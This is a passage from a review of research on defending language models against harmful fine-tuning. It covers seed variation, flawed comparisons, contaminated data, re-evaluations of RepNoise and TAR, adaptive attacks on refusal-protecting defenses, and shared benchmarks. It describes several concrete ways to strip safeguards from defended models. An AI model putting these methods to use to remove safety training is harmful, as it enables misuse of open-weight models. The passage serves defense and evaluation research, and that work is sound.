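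Tuning does not explain the whole advantage of the new methods. The strength of 50 also worked on the other two models that Lu and colleagues tested, with average scores of 6.1% and 7.3%. Entesari and Fazlyab searched over the three settings of their own method on Qwen-3.5-4B. Every version scored between 30% and 35% on a test where Vaccine scored 68.8% and Booster 66.5%, so their method would have won with almost any of those settings. The paper does not show how much Vaccine and Booster would have gained from a similar search. Even less is clear about Ham and colleagues' comparison, because their main text does not give the baselines' settings.

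The original papers have the opposite bias, since researchers had every reason to find settings that worked on their own tests. We should therefore expect lower scores in later papers even if everyone acted in good faith, and a defense's true performance on a new model may lie somewhere between the original and later scores.

Comparisons can also leave out simple alternatives, so a defense that beats Vaccine and Booster has not necessarily beaten the simplest options open to a provider. Ham and colleagues took a model with no prior safety training and trained it on the customer's data and safety examples together. At $p = 0.5$ it scored 15.7%, while Lisa, the best of the four baselines in that test, scored 49.2%. They also filtered the customer's data with a moderation model, which reduced the undefended score from 71.3% to 1.5%. The filter had an advantage because some of its training data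 came from BeaverTails, as the attack did. With AlpacaEval as the user's task, the undefended model scored higher with the filter (46.5%) than without it (23.7%), which is hard to explain.

Copying a baseline's settings from its original paper is reasonable because it takes little work, is easy to check, and shows what a practitioner would get by following that paper. Tuning an alignment-stage defense on the test attack would also give it an unfair advantage, because the developer has to finish the defense before seeing the attack. But developers know which model they are defending, so a fairer comparison would tune every defense on that model, with the same number of trials and a practice attack that differs from the one in the final test.

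## What happens when the original tests are repeated

A defense's score can change with the model, safety dataset or training settings, and it can also change by chance. Researchers can estimate the effect of chance by repeating a test without substantive changes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues did this for fine-tuned models without defenses in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Another group repeated the original tests of RepNoise and TAR, and both defenses sometimes failed against attacks they had survived in the original papers.

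### How much scores vary by chance

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two harmless instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. After each of five epochs, they gave the model 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model classified each answer by whether it fulfilled the request.

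Fine-tuning made the models considerably more harmful in every case, but the scores depended on the random seed. Among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, the largest gap between seeds was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly. Its harmful score was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 answers.

Some of this variation comes from the test itself. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token. When Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model five times at a temperature of 0.7, its score changed from test to test, generally by more than the original model's score did. Asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one model refused in one answer and wrote racist abuse in another.

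The fine-tuned Llama models were always more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed might have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

A range of 9 points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. If two equally good defenses both varied that much, and researchers ran each of them once, the scores would differ by more than about 11 points 5% of the time. If the researchers averaged five runs of each, that threshold would fall to about 5 points. Variation between runs could therefore explain Lisa's improvement of about 2 points in one test by Entesari and Fazlyab, but Booster's original improvement of about 25 points is far too large.

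Tests that go through a fine-tuning service are harder to repeat, because the provider can change the conditions. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the two harmless datasets, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten of the benchmark's questions, and they had to continue without those questions.

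### Five seeds against RepNoise and TAR

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* applies the same idea to defended models. Researchers at Princeton University and Google released it in December 2024 and published it at ICLR 2025, the machine learning conference where Tamirisa and colleagues also published TAR. Its joint first author Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Princeton researchers ran all the tests on Llama models.

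The repeated tests covered RepNoise and TAR because both papers define a threat model and state conditions under which the defense fails. The tests used the models that the original authors released, which were Llama-2-7B-Chat with RepNoise and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR's safeguard against hazardous biological knowledge. They also kept to the original threat models, so every attack was a form of fine-tuning, and the harmful-data attacks on RepNoise used only the three learning rates from its main results.

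The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always picked the most likely token, so the test gave the same result every time. The Princeton team reproduced the published scores with those settings. They then shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack with five seeds. At learning rates of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the most harmful of the five defended models was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The published scores were correct, but each was a single result within the wide range of the five runs.

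For TAR, the team repeated three attacks from the original paper, each lasting 1,000 steps. Before any attack, the defended model answered about 25% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, which is what guessing would give. According to the TAR paper, two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. The published figures were again within the range of the new runs. But each attack raised accuracy above 60% in the most successful of its five runs, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct without TAR scored about 71%. Tamirisa and colleagues meant to shuffle their data, but the Princeton team found that a library function in the code could undo the shuffling or override the chosen seed.

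For the two attacks that had originally failed, accuracy ranged from about 25% to over 60% depending on the seed. That range is roughly four times the largest gap that Fraser and colleagues found in undefended models. The team found extremely large gradients in the first few steps of both attacks and suspects that the resulting weight changes damaged the model. When they made the learning rate rise more gradually and then decline, training became stable and the attack succeeded consistently. Part of TAR's protection seems to have come from making training unstable, which may explain the variation between seeds, because instability can ruin one run but not another.

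This variation helps an attacker who can keep the best of several runs. If an attack works in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs works is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. The Princeton team estimated that one of these attacks on TAR takes at most about $9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, so five attacks take negligible compute compared with training an eight-billion-parameter model from scratch.

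### A different training program and cleaner data

The team also repeated the attacks with a widely used training program from Hugging Face instead of the original authors' programs. With this program, the attacks on TAR generally became more stable and more successful, and the attacks on RepNoise made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one.

For RepNoise, the Princeton team changed both the training program and the temperature used in testing. Training programs usually add filler tokens, called padding, to bring short examples up to a common length. The original code mistakenly trained the model to predict the padding and the questions as well as the answers, which may have weakened the attack. The new program trained it only on the answers. The team tested the models at a temperature of 0.9, while the original test always took the most likely token. Results from Fraser and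 colleagues suggest that a higher temperature alone can raise a harmful score somewhat. The experiment therefore shows that a standard version of the attack defeats RepNoise, but not how much of the difference in results is due to the new program.

The RepNoise data had a more serious fault. 
About three quarters of the test examples (75.3%) also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. This overlap could have biased the results in either direction, since the defender and the attacker had both trained on most of the test set. The labels were also a problem, because BeaverTails contains repeated questions with conflicting safety labels, and the original code used individual labels instead of taking a majority vote.

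To check whether the overlap mattered, the Princeton team built new attack and test sets from BeaverTails that shared no examples with each other or with the defense's training data. The new test set had 699 questions. After attacks with 1,000 and 4,986 examples, the models with and without RepNoise again did not differ significantly. The overlap therefore does not explain why the defense failed. Neither does unfamiliar data, because all the examples came from BeaverTails, as did the defense's training data.

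### Hidden knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues released two versions of the TAR model for biosecurity, v1 and v2. The standard test of hazardous knowledge presents multiple-choice questions as plain text and counts the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer. On this test v1 scored 24.0%, which suggests that it had lost the knowledge. But when the Princeton team added the special marker that normally opens a text, v1's score rose to 39.8%. They also put the questions in Llama 3's chat format, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the letter it chose, which gave an accuracy above 45%.

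None of these tests involved fine-tuning. The v1 model still had much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove, and the standard test had failed to detect it.

Tamirisa and colleagues released v2 after the Princeton team had finished testing v1. They explained that the data for preserving the model's ordinary abilities had mistakenly included many biology examples, which they removed for v2. The correction worked, in that v2's score stayed near 25% however the team presented the questions. At Tamirisa and colleagues' request, the team used v2 for its main results, including the tests with five seeds.

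But v2 had not lost the knowledge for good either. When the team fine-tuned it on biology text that TAR's developers had selected as harmless, its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered. Similarly, fine-tuning a model protected by RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples made it answer many harmful questions again. The team argues that if a defense had really removed knowledge, training on data without that knowledge could not bring it back.

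This argument is convincing for RepNoise, because 100 harmless examples could hardly have taught the model to answer such a variety of harmful questions. It is a little weaker for TAR, because some of the more than 42,000 examples of biology text in the harmless set might have helped with the hazardous questions. The RepNoise paper's claim of protection does not extend to harmless data, so the result counts more against the paper's explanation of how the defense works than against that claim.

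### What TAR did to the rest of the model

TAR had large side effects even before anyone attacked the model. The table's scores are percentages. Higher is better in the first four rows, and lower is safer in the last two.

| Test | No defense | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
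| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The models did badly on mathematics, reasoning and programming because they often wrote nonsense. MMLU misses most of this damage because it only requires choosing between four letters. A paper that measured general ability with MMLU alone would report a loss of about ten points and miss that the models had lost almost all their ability to do school mathematics.

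These figures also favor TAR, because the Princeton team tested each model with and without the opening marker and reported the better result. With the marker, v2 scored 0.1% on GSM8K.

The correction that made v2 better at withholding hazardous knowledge also made it worse at answering harmless questions on related subjects. When the team asked 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", the perplexity of the answers (higher is less coherent) was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for v1 and 16.4 for v2.

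TAR also made the model more willing to fulfill other kinds of harmful requests. The team suggests that the model forgot some of its original safety training while learning the new safeguard. A developer who tested only hazardous biology would see an improvement, even though the model had become less safe in other ways.

TAR fails the stability condition that Rosati and colleagues set for defenses, because the defended model can no longer do school mathematics. Few developers would want to release such a model, even if its safeguard against hazardous biology were unbreakable.

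### In defense of the original papers

The Princeton team could reproduce the published numbers and did not accuse anyone of misreporting results. It also checked with the developers of both defenses that its implementations were correct. The paper's acknowledgments thank members of both groups for discussions and feedback.

Both original papers had also disclosed some failures. The RepNoise paper warned that high learning rates could break the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that LoRA fine-tuning largely defeated TAR and that TAR improved refusals only marginally. The Princeton team mainly criticizes what the TAR paper emphasized. By their count, 20 of the paper's 28 test attacks on biosecurity used the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. The successful LoRA attacks therefore had little effect on the average in the main results, although LoRA is common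 and takes little compute.

According to the Princeton team, the TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance only to "hundreds of steps" in the published abstract, perhaps because they revised the paper. The narrower claim is a weak defense of TAR, even though an attack of 1,000 steps strictly exceeds it, because the three attacks in the test with five seeds came from the TAR paper itself.

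A better objection is that a defense can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. If an attack on a defended model works in two runs out of five, the attacker needs two or three attempts on average instead of one. The Princeton team acknowledges that a defense might raise the average cost of an attack, but they did not study this because they were interested in the worst case. But the attack costs so little that even multiplying its cost by five would deter almost nobody.

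The re-evaluation's results with five seeds are hard to dispute, since the team used the original authors' models and code and could reproduce the published scores. Its broader conclusion that neither defense removes harmful information is more open to argument, especially for TAR, and so is any suggestion that other defenses would fail in the same way. The survey by Huang and colleagues calls the re-evaluation's claims "very controversial", which fits these broader claims better than the five-seed results.

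The wording also varies between versions of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, though the preprint and the conference version report the same main results. The preprint states that scores on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark can be unrelated to whether a model has lost the knowledge, but the conference version omits this sentence. The conference version also moves the tables of TAR's side effects and the account of its contaminated data from the main text to the appendices, where a reader could easily miss them. The abstract on the conference website has the strongest wording, warning against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state". The abstract in the paper itself calls only for a more careful description of the methods' limits.

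### What two cases can show about other defenses

The Princeton team recommends that researchers either limit their claims or test them much more widely, and compares this with how safes are rated. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools. A similar claim for a language model might be that it resists 1,000 steps of training on all its weights, at learning rates up to a stated maximum, in the worst of five runs.

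A claim like this would be much easier to check and compare than a general claim of durability, but it may not be enough for open weights. A rating that left out LoRA, for example, would be honest but offer little reassurance. Fifteen minutes of protection can be enough for a safe because a guard may arrive in that time, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model. Once one person has removed a safeguard, they can also share the resulting model with everyone else.

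RepNoise and TAR may share weaknesses that other defenses do not have, because both are alignment-stage defenses for open-weight models and both train the model to turn its activations on harmful text into something close to random noise. They also face the most powerful attacker, so these two cases do not show that Lisa or Booster fails in a fine-tuning service. But the team chose them partly because their papers were unusually clear about threat models and failures, so there is little reason to expect more careful tests in other papers. Better evidence on other defenses comes from tests that cover many at once, such as TamperBench, which also includes TAR.

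The choice of seed matters less in a fine-tuning service, where a customer who wants five attempts has to pay for five jobs that the provider can inspect. But a provider with thousands of customers will still get some runs with unlucky seeds, so it needs to know both the average harmful score and how much the score varies.

Safe LoRA is a quite different kind of defense, but how well it appears to work also depends on a small choice in the test, which is the version of the trained model that researchers pick. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. With ordinary LoRA, the most accurate version gave harmful answers to 3.6% of the safety questions. With Safe LoRA, the safest version did so for 3.3%, a slight improvement, but the most accurate version did so for 6.7%, nearly double the ordinary LoRA figure.

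## What happens when the attack is changed or strengthened

The Princeton team changed random seeds and training programs, but took most of its attacks from the papers it was checking. An attacker can also train for longer, use another method, or study the defense for weak points. Research on image classifiers shows how much this matters. Small changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Many papers proposed defenses, but Zloczower and colleagues recount that these routinely failed once an attacker did something slightly different from the original test. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images.

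The lesson was that a defense should be tested against an adaptive attack, one chosen with knowledge of how the defense works. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues also recommended plotting an attack's success rate against its number of steps and checking that doubling the steps does not raise the success rate. They could think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Language model researchers have repeated some of these mistakes. Zloczower and colleagues note that researchers often use a fixed set of attacks to test defenses against jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals). In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks and broke twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Carlini also co-wrote the re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR.

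### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues applied the 2019 check to harmful fine-tuning. They took six of the fifteen defenses they had classified (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) and used each one on four open chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Then they attacked all the defended models, and the four undefended ones, by fine-tuning them with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails.

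Each attack ran for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at one of three peak learning rates ($10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$). Testing six defenses on four models at each learning rate gave 72 defended runs. At 21 points in each run, a judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how useful they would be for the request. The model also answered 600 multiple-choice questions as a rough test of its general ability.

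The defended model became more harmful in all 72 runs. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. With Vaccine on Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, it rose from 0.013 to 0.393 without any loss of general ability, which rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. On Llama-3.1 at the same learning rate, the six defenses gave almost no protection. The defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

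The exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. But this model was weak from the start, with a general ability of 42.5% compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and at the highest learning rate it fell to 37.8%. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. That is about what guessing gives on questions with four options, so an attacker would have little use for the model.

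"More harmful than at the start" is a weak criterion, since a rise of 0.022 meets it as well as a rise of 0.5. The comparison with the undefended model matters more, and its result varied between models and defenses. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model, which suggests that the delay was often short.

The attack also involved much more harmful training than usual. The standard Antibody test exposes the model to harmful examples 4,000 times (200 examples over 20 epochs). This attack did so 27,000 times, with no benign data in between, so the number of steps accounts for only part of the difference from earlier tests.

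Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run, one dataset and one training objective. The differences between defenses on Llama-3.1 are too small to support a ranking from single runs, but chance could hardly produce 72 rises averaging 0.372. They chose the settings of four defenses by testing harmfulness and ability, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the last saved version of the model, which may have put those two at a disadvantage. They also adapted SAM-unlearning, which was originally meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Three epochs is also a short attack, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer one.

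### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights may not need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to bypass refusals using two well-known methods that require few resources and no fine-tuning. They tested these methods on models defended with TAR and with SEAM, which is designed to make harmful training damage the model. According to their summary, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defense, model and benchmark.

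SEAM gave little protection. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the stronger of the two attacks succeeded on 73% of BeaverTails prompts with SEAM and on 85% without a defense. TAR protected better, at 26%, but its figures are less reliable. TAR's score on the HarmBench benchmark was already 29% before any attack, which contradicts the summary, and the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack.

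Kuo and colleagues also counted a prompt as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the attack produced a harmful answer, so their success rates are for a persistent attacker. Against SEAM, a single random variant worked on only 4% to 5% of prompts, while at least one of 20 random variants worked on 39% to 56%. Someone who has the weights can easily try 20 variants, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

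Tamirisa and colleagues excluded prompt-based attacks from TAR's threat model, and neither defense was presented as stopping every kind of misuse. The results therefore do not refute the original claims about fine-tuning, but they show that resistance to fine-tuning may offer little protection if the knowledge is still in the model and an attacker can reach it more easily another way. Kuo and colleagues propose an addition to the safety training that lowers the success rates by 10% to 20%, which would still leave SEAM easy to break.

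### Attackers who know the defense

Zloczower and colleagues used the same attack against every defense and varied only its length. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tailored attacks to particular defenses. They began with the idea that if researchers can find the layers that determine whether a model refuses, a provider can protect refusals by freezing those layers during fine-tuning.

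To find the layers to protect, they fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and then replaced its internal state at one layer with that of the original model. Refusals came back when they did this at or above a certain depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, protecting everything up to that depth meant freezing 18 of the 32 layers. They then repeated the attack on the remaining layers with 100 harmful examples. The original model had refused 92% to 96% of harmful prompts, and the attacked model refused at most 1%, with or without the freeze. When they searched again for the depth at which refusals came back, it had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, so the attack had done its damage in higher layers.

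The result was similar on five other models, though the size of the failure depends on the measure. On OLMo-2-13B, for example, almost no answers contained an explicit refusal, but the share that a moderation model marked as unsafe was 89–95% without the freeze and 23–63% with it. Many answers neither refused nor helped, and most of these included a legal or ethical warning. The defense could therefore look partly successful in a paper that measured only unsafe answers, even though it would look like a complete failure in one that counted refusals.

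Lee and colleagues also tested a repair applied after fine-tuning, which removes the two largest components of the weight change. It restored refusals to between 76% and 100% on four models after short attacks. But on Llama-3.1-8B, training for eight epochs instead of three left the repaired model with only 35% of its original refusal rate. An adaptive attacker, who designed the training around the repair, reduced this to zero. The adaptive attack was tested on one model with 50 prompts, but it worked with all three seeds.

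From these failures they derive five checks:

1. **Tell the attacker about the defense.** Both the freeze and the repair failed against an attacker who knew about them.
2. **Report results over a range of attack strengths.** On Llama-3.1-8B, the freeze still worked with ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25.
3. **Test harmless prompts too.** One version of the repair restored refusals to 98% but also refused 66% of harmless prompts.
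4. **Compare the defense with a control that changes the model just as much.** Against the adaptive attacks, simply shrinking the weight change worked as well as a projection like Safe LoRA's.
5. **Give the defender a way to notice failure.** A detector that Lee and colleagues built caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

The checks are meant for defenses that protect a particular part of the model, but most of them apply more widely. The fourth check would have helped with Entesari and Fazlyab's puzzling results on Qwen-3.5-4B, where the defended models had much longer safety training than the undefended one. The fifth matters most to a provider, which can withhold a model if it knows the repair has failed. Ten of the eleven failures the detector missed came from ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, with no attempt to evade detection.

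### What defense papers call an adaptive attack

Some researchers test their own defense against what they call adaptive attacks. Jiang and Pan did this for MetaDefense, which has the model check each question and each partial answer for harm. Their attacker fine-tunes the model on data with added labels that describe harmful material as harmless. The harmful score stayed at or below 0.2%.

Jiang and Pan also extended an attack from 20 to 100 epochs, with harmful questions worded to get past refusals. MetaDefense's score rose only from 2.0% to 2.4%, while Booster's rose from 59.4% to 71.2% and the undefended model's from 41.4% to 74.3%. This is good evidence that longer training on the same data does not wear the defense down. The adaptive test is weaker evidence because it covers one idea on one model. Jiang and Pan conclude that MetaDefense relies on a deeper recognition of harm rather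 than on surface wording, but an attacker who knew how the check worked could try many other approaches.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) goes much further. It introduces PATCHER, an alignment-stage defense for open-weight models that simulates a long attack and reuses the result. In each round, the developer trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. For the next 1,000 steps, the developer trains the model to refuse both with and without that change:

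$$\min_\theta \; \alpha L_s(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) L_s(\theta)$$

As before, $L_s$ is the safety loss, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Reusing $\delta$ keeps the compute needed for the long simulation manageable. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training and 3.32 hours for Booster.

In the main test, the attacker trains all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 harmful and 800 mathematics examples. PATCHER's developers then varied the training settings, training objective, data order and fine-tuning method. The table gives some of the resulting harmful scores, in percent, averaged over three sets of prompts.

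| Attack | No defense | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| Different optimizer (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Preference-based objective, first setting | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Preference-based objective, second setting | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| LoRA, original learning rate | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| LoRA, learning rate five times higher | 67.5 | 61.0 |

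PATCHER's 30-point advantage in the main test shrinks to between 6 and 16 points at higher learning rates and disappears with the preference-based objective. Its developers report these results themselves and describe a moderately higher learning rate as a potential threat. The LoRA rows also show that testing only one attack can be misleading, because at the original learning rate LoRA hardly harms even the undefended model, so almost any defense would look excellent.

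The choice of judge matters at least as much. The main test counts an answer as harmful if the language model Qwen3-Max gives it the worst rating. The developers repeated the scoring with four other judges, and the undefended model scored between 13.5% and 21.6% and PATCHER between 10.2% and 16.9%. PATCHER did better with every judge, but only by 3 to 6 points. The developers treat this as support for their conclusion. It does support the ranking, but it also suggests that most of the 30-point advantage depends on one judge.

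They tuned the baselines more carefully than usual, searching over eight settings for Vaccine and sixteen combinations for Booster on the model they were defending. Even so, Vaccine scored 64.3% and Booster 54.9% in the main test, both worse than no defense. Poor tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for the poor results here than in papers that copied the original settings. A better explanation may be that researchers had mostly tested both defenses with LoRA, while this attack trains all the weights.

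Most of these tests are not adaptive in the sense used for image classifiers, where an attack is designed around the specific defense. A higher learning rate or a different optimizer is sensible to try against any defense and requires no knowledge of PATCHER. The longer attacks of Zloczower and colleagues and the methods of Kuo and colleagues are not adaptive either. Of the tests described here, the attack on Lee and colleagues' repair comes closest. Many defenses fail against general changes even before anyone has tried to exploit how they work.

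Developers of a defense and outside testers also have different incentives to look for failures. A developer who finds a successful attack has to report a weakness or improve the defense, whereas an outsider who finds one has a result to publish. The PATCHER paper shows that developers can report their own failures in detail. Outsiders may give too little attention to settings where a defense works.

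### How far a defense can slow an attacker

Defenses that cannot stop an attacker may still make the attack more expensive. The PATCHER paper gives a theoretical reason why this becomes harder as the attack gets longer. Suppose the developer simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the attacker later takes $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, which is at least as many. The developer wants to train in the direction that makes the model safest after the full attack but can only estimate that direction. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error $\sigma$ of the estimate satisfies

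$$\sigma \le \eta\big[M_h T_{\text{test}} + M_s G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $M_h$ and $M_s$ limit how sharply the harmful loss and the safety loss can curve, and $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safety gradient. If the simulation is as long as the attack, the second term disappears, but the first still grows with the length of the attack. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that a short simulation must fail. It also makes the generous assumption that the developer simulates the attack with the attacker's data and learning rate.

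The experiments partly support this. Simulations of up to 50 steps gave no robust protection. Protection improved quickly as the simulation grew to 300 steps, and more slowly after that. PATCHER also kept its advantage when the attacker trained for longer on the same 1,000 examples, but it weakened as the number of different examples increased, an effect that an attack budget stated only in steps would not capture.

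The number of fine-tuning steps a defense can resist depends on the learning rate. Tamirisa and colleagues claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps. Rosati and colleagues, who proposed SpecDef, measured how many steps it takes to restore a TAR model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to more than 60%. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. The attack needed about 126 steps at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and about 66 at $10^{-5}$. The claim holds at the lowest learning rate, but an attacker would have no reason to choose that rate.

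Rosati and colleagues also examine whether any defense of this kind could work. They treat defenses as ways to control how many steps training takes to reach a good solution. Where the loss curves sharply, an optimizer has to take small steps to remain stable. Let $\Lambda$ be the constant that bounds this curvature and $d$ the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants. The number of steps that guarantees a solution grows with $(\Lambda d)^2$ for ordinary gradient descent and with $d\sqrt{\Lambda}$ for the best possible method of the same type under favorable conditions.

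A developer could try to increase $d$, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. The developer could also try to trap the attacker at a bad solution, but such traps are rare, hard to find and easy to escape. The remaining option is to increase the curvature, $\Lambda$, as SpecDef does. Making $\Lambda$ a hundred times larger would multiply the number of steps by 10,000 in the first case but only by 10 in the second.

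An attacker can also change the curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of these defenses, including SpecDef, and make training fast again. The only drawback for the attacker is a linear increase in the model's size. They conclude that future defenses have to do something other than slow training down. The proof makes a larger version of the same idea look unpromising against skilled attackers who have the weights, though it doesn't show that every defense must fail. Rosati and colleagues still think slower training can help prevent accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to undo the slowdown.

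### Is the worst case a fair test for a service?

Many of the defenses that fail these tests, such as Vaccine and Booster, were designed for fine-tuning services, not for open weights. A customer of such a service can't make the model larger to undo SpecDef or raise the learning rate to get past PATCHER, so it would be unfair to count such attacks against a defense designed for a service.

The worst case for a service should cover what a customer controls, which is mainly the data. Some of the results remain troubling by that standard. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiment, harmfulness rose in all 24 defended runs at the lowest learning rate too. That rate, $10^{-5}$, is the one most service papers use. The data was wholly harmful, which screening would probably catch, but Huang and colleagues want a defense to work at every harmful-data ratio. A provider could also reasonably limit the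 number of epochs, though the three used in the experiment are not many.

Defenses need a different test for customers who upload harmful data by accident. These customers do not study the defense or choose the worst possible examples, so a defense that fails against an expert may still work well for them. For example, when Lee and colleagues tested their freeze on Llama-3.1-8B with 5% of a customer's 100 examples harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts and learned the customer's task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze protects against accidental uploads when a few percent of the data is harmful, but not against anyone who can choose the percentage.

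A provider can combine such a defense with screening, which by the earlier estimate could lower the harmful share of a dataset from 20% to about 2%. That is well within the range where the freeze worked, but the roughly 15 harmful examples left may still be too many, because on wholly harmful data the freeze worked with 10 examples and had failed by 25. The estimate also assumes that the filter misses examples at random, but a customer who knew the filter could look for material it tends to miss. A service defense therefore still needs adaptive tests, but with an attacker who can change only the data.

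## Shared benchmarks and what they find

A shared benchmark tests many defenses against the same attacks and scores them the same way, which should remove most of the differences that make separate papers hard to compare. Four such benchmarks appeared in 2025 and 2026, but they assume different attackers, use different scores and have few defenses in common.

### Four attempts at a common test

In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) found that over 60% of 24 recent defenses were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense used. Their toolkit of the same name tests defenses for fine-tuning services. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, presented earlier that year at the NDSS security conference, Gong, Ran and colleagues described a framework that covers both services and open weights.

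The other two benchmarks concern open weights. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, grew out of SafeTuneBed and shares three authors with it, so the two are not independent. *TAMPERTEST*, by Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), tracks a model throughout an attack instead of testing it only at the end.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Safety score | Role of general ability | Defenses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
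| NDSS framework | Customer or holder of the weights; prompts, fine-tuning and direct weight editing | Share of answers that a classifier flags | Combined with harmfulness in one score | Data filters, re-alignment after fine-tuning, three "detoxification" methods |
| SafeTuneBed | Customer; 0%, 5% or 30% harmful data | Share of answers without a refusal phrase; rating from 1 to 5 | Reported separately | Lisa, Vaccine |
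| TamperBench | Holder of the weights; nine attacks, most with a search for the best settings | StrongREJECT, from 0 to 1 | Attacks that cost more than 10% do not count | Booster, CRL, CTRL, LAT, ReFAT, RR, RSN-Tune, SDD, TAR, Targeted Vaccine |
| TamperTest | Holder of the weights; four datasets, 500 steps, fixed settings | Error rate on hazardous biology questions | Multiplied by safety | LAT, RR, TAR |

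Only LAT, RR and TAR appear in more than one row. RepNoise, a common baseline in defense papers, appears in none.

### Results for fine-tuning services

SafeTuneBed fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven user tasks and compared Lisa and Vaccine with ordinary LoRA. The paper also lists Safe LoRA but leaves it out of the discussion of results. When the user's task was Alpaca and 30% of the data was harmful, average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.01 for Lisa, 3.28 for Vaccine and 3.53 for ordinary LoRA.

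On wholly benign data, Lisa did worse than Vaccine and ordinary LoRA. Up to 39% of its answers to harmful prompts lacked a refusal phrase, compared with at most 25% for the other two. Lisa did well as a baseline in later papers, but those comparisons included harmful data. A provider whose customers are mostly harmless might therefore lose some safety by adopting it.

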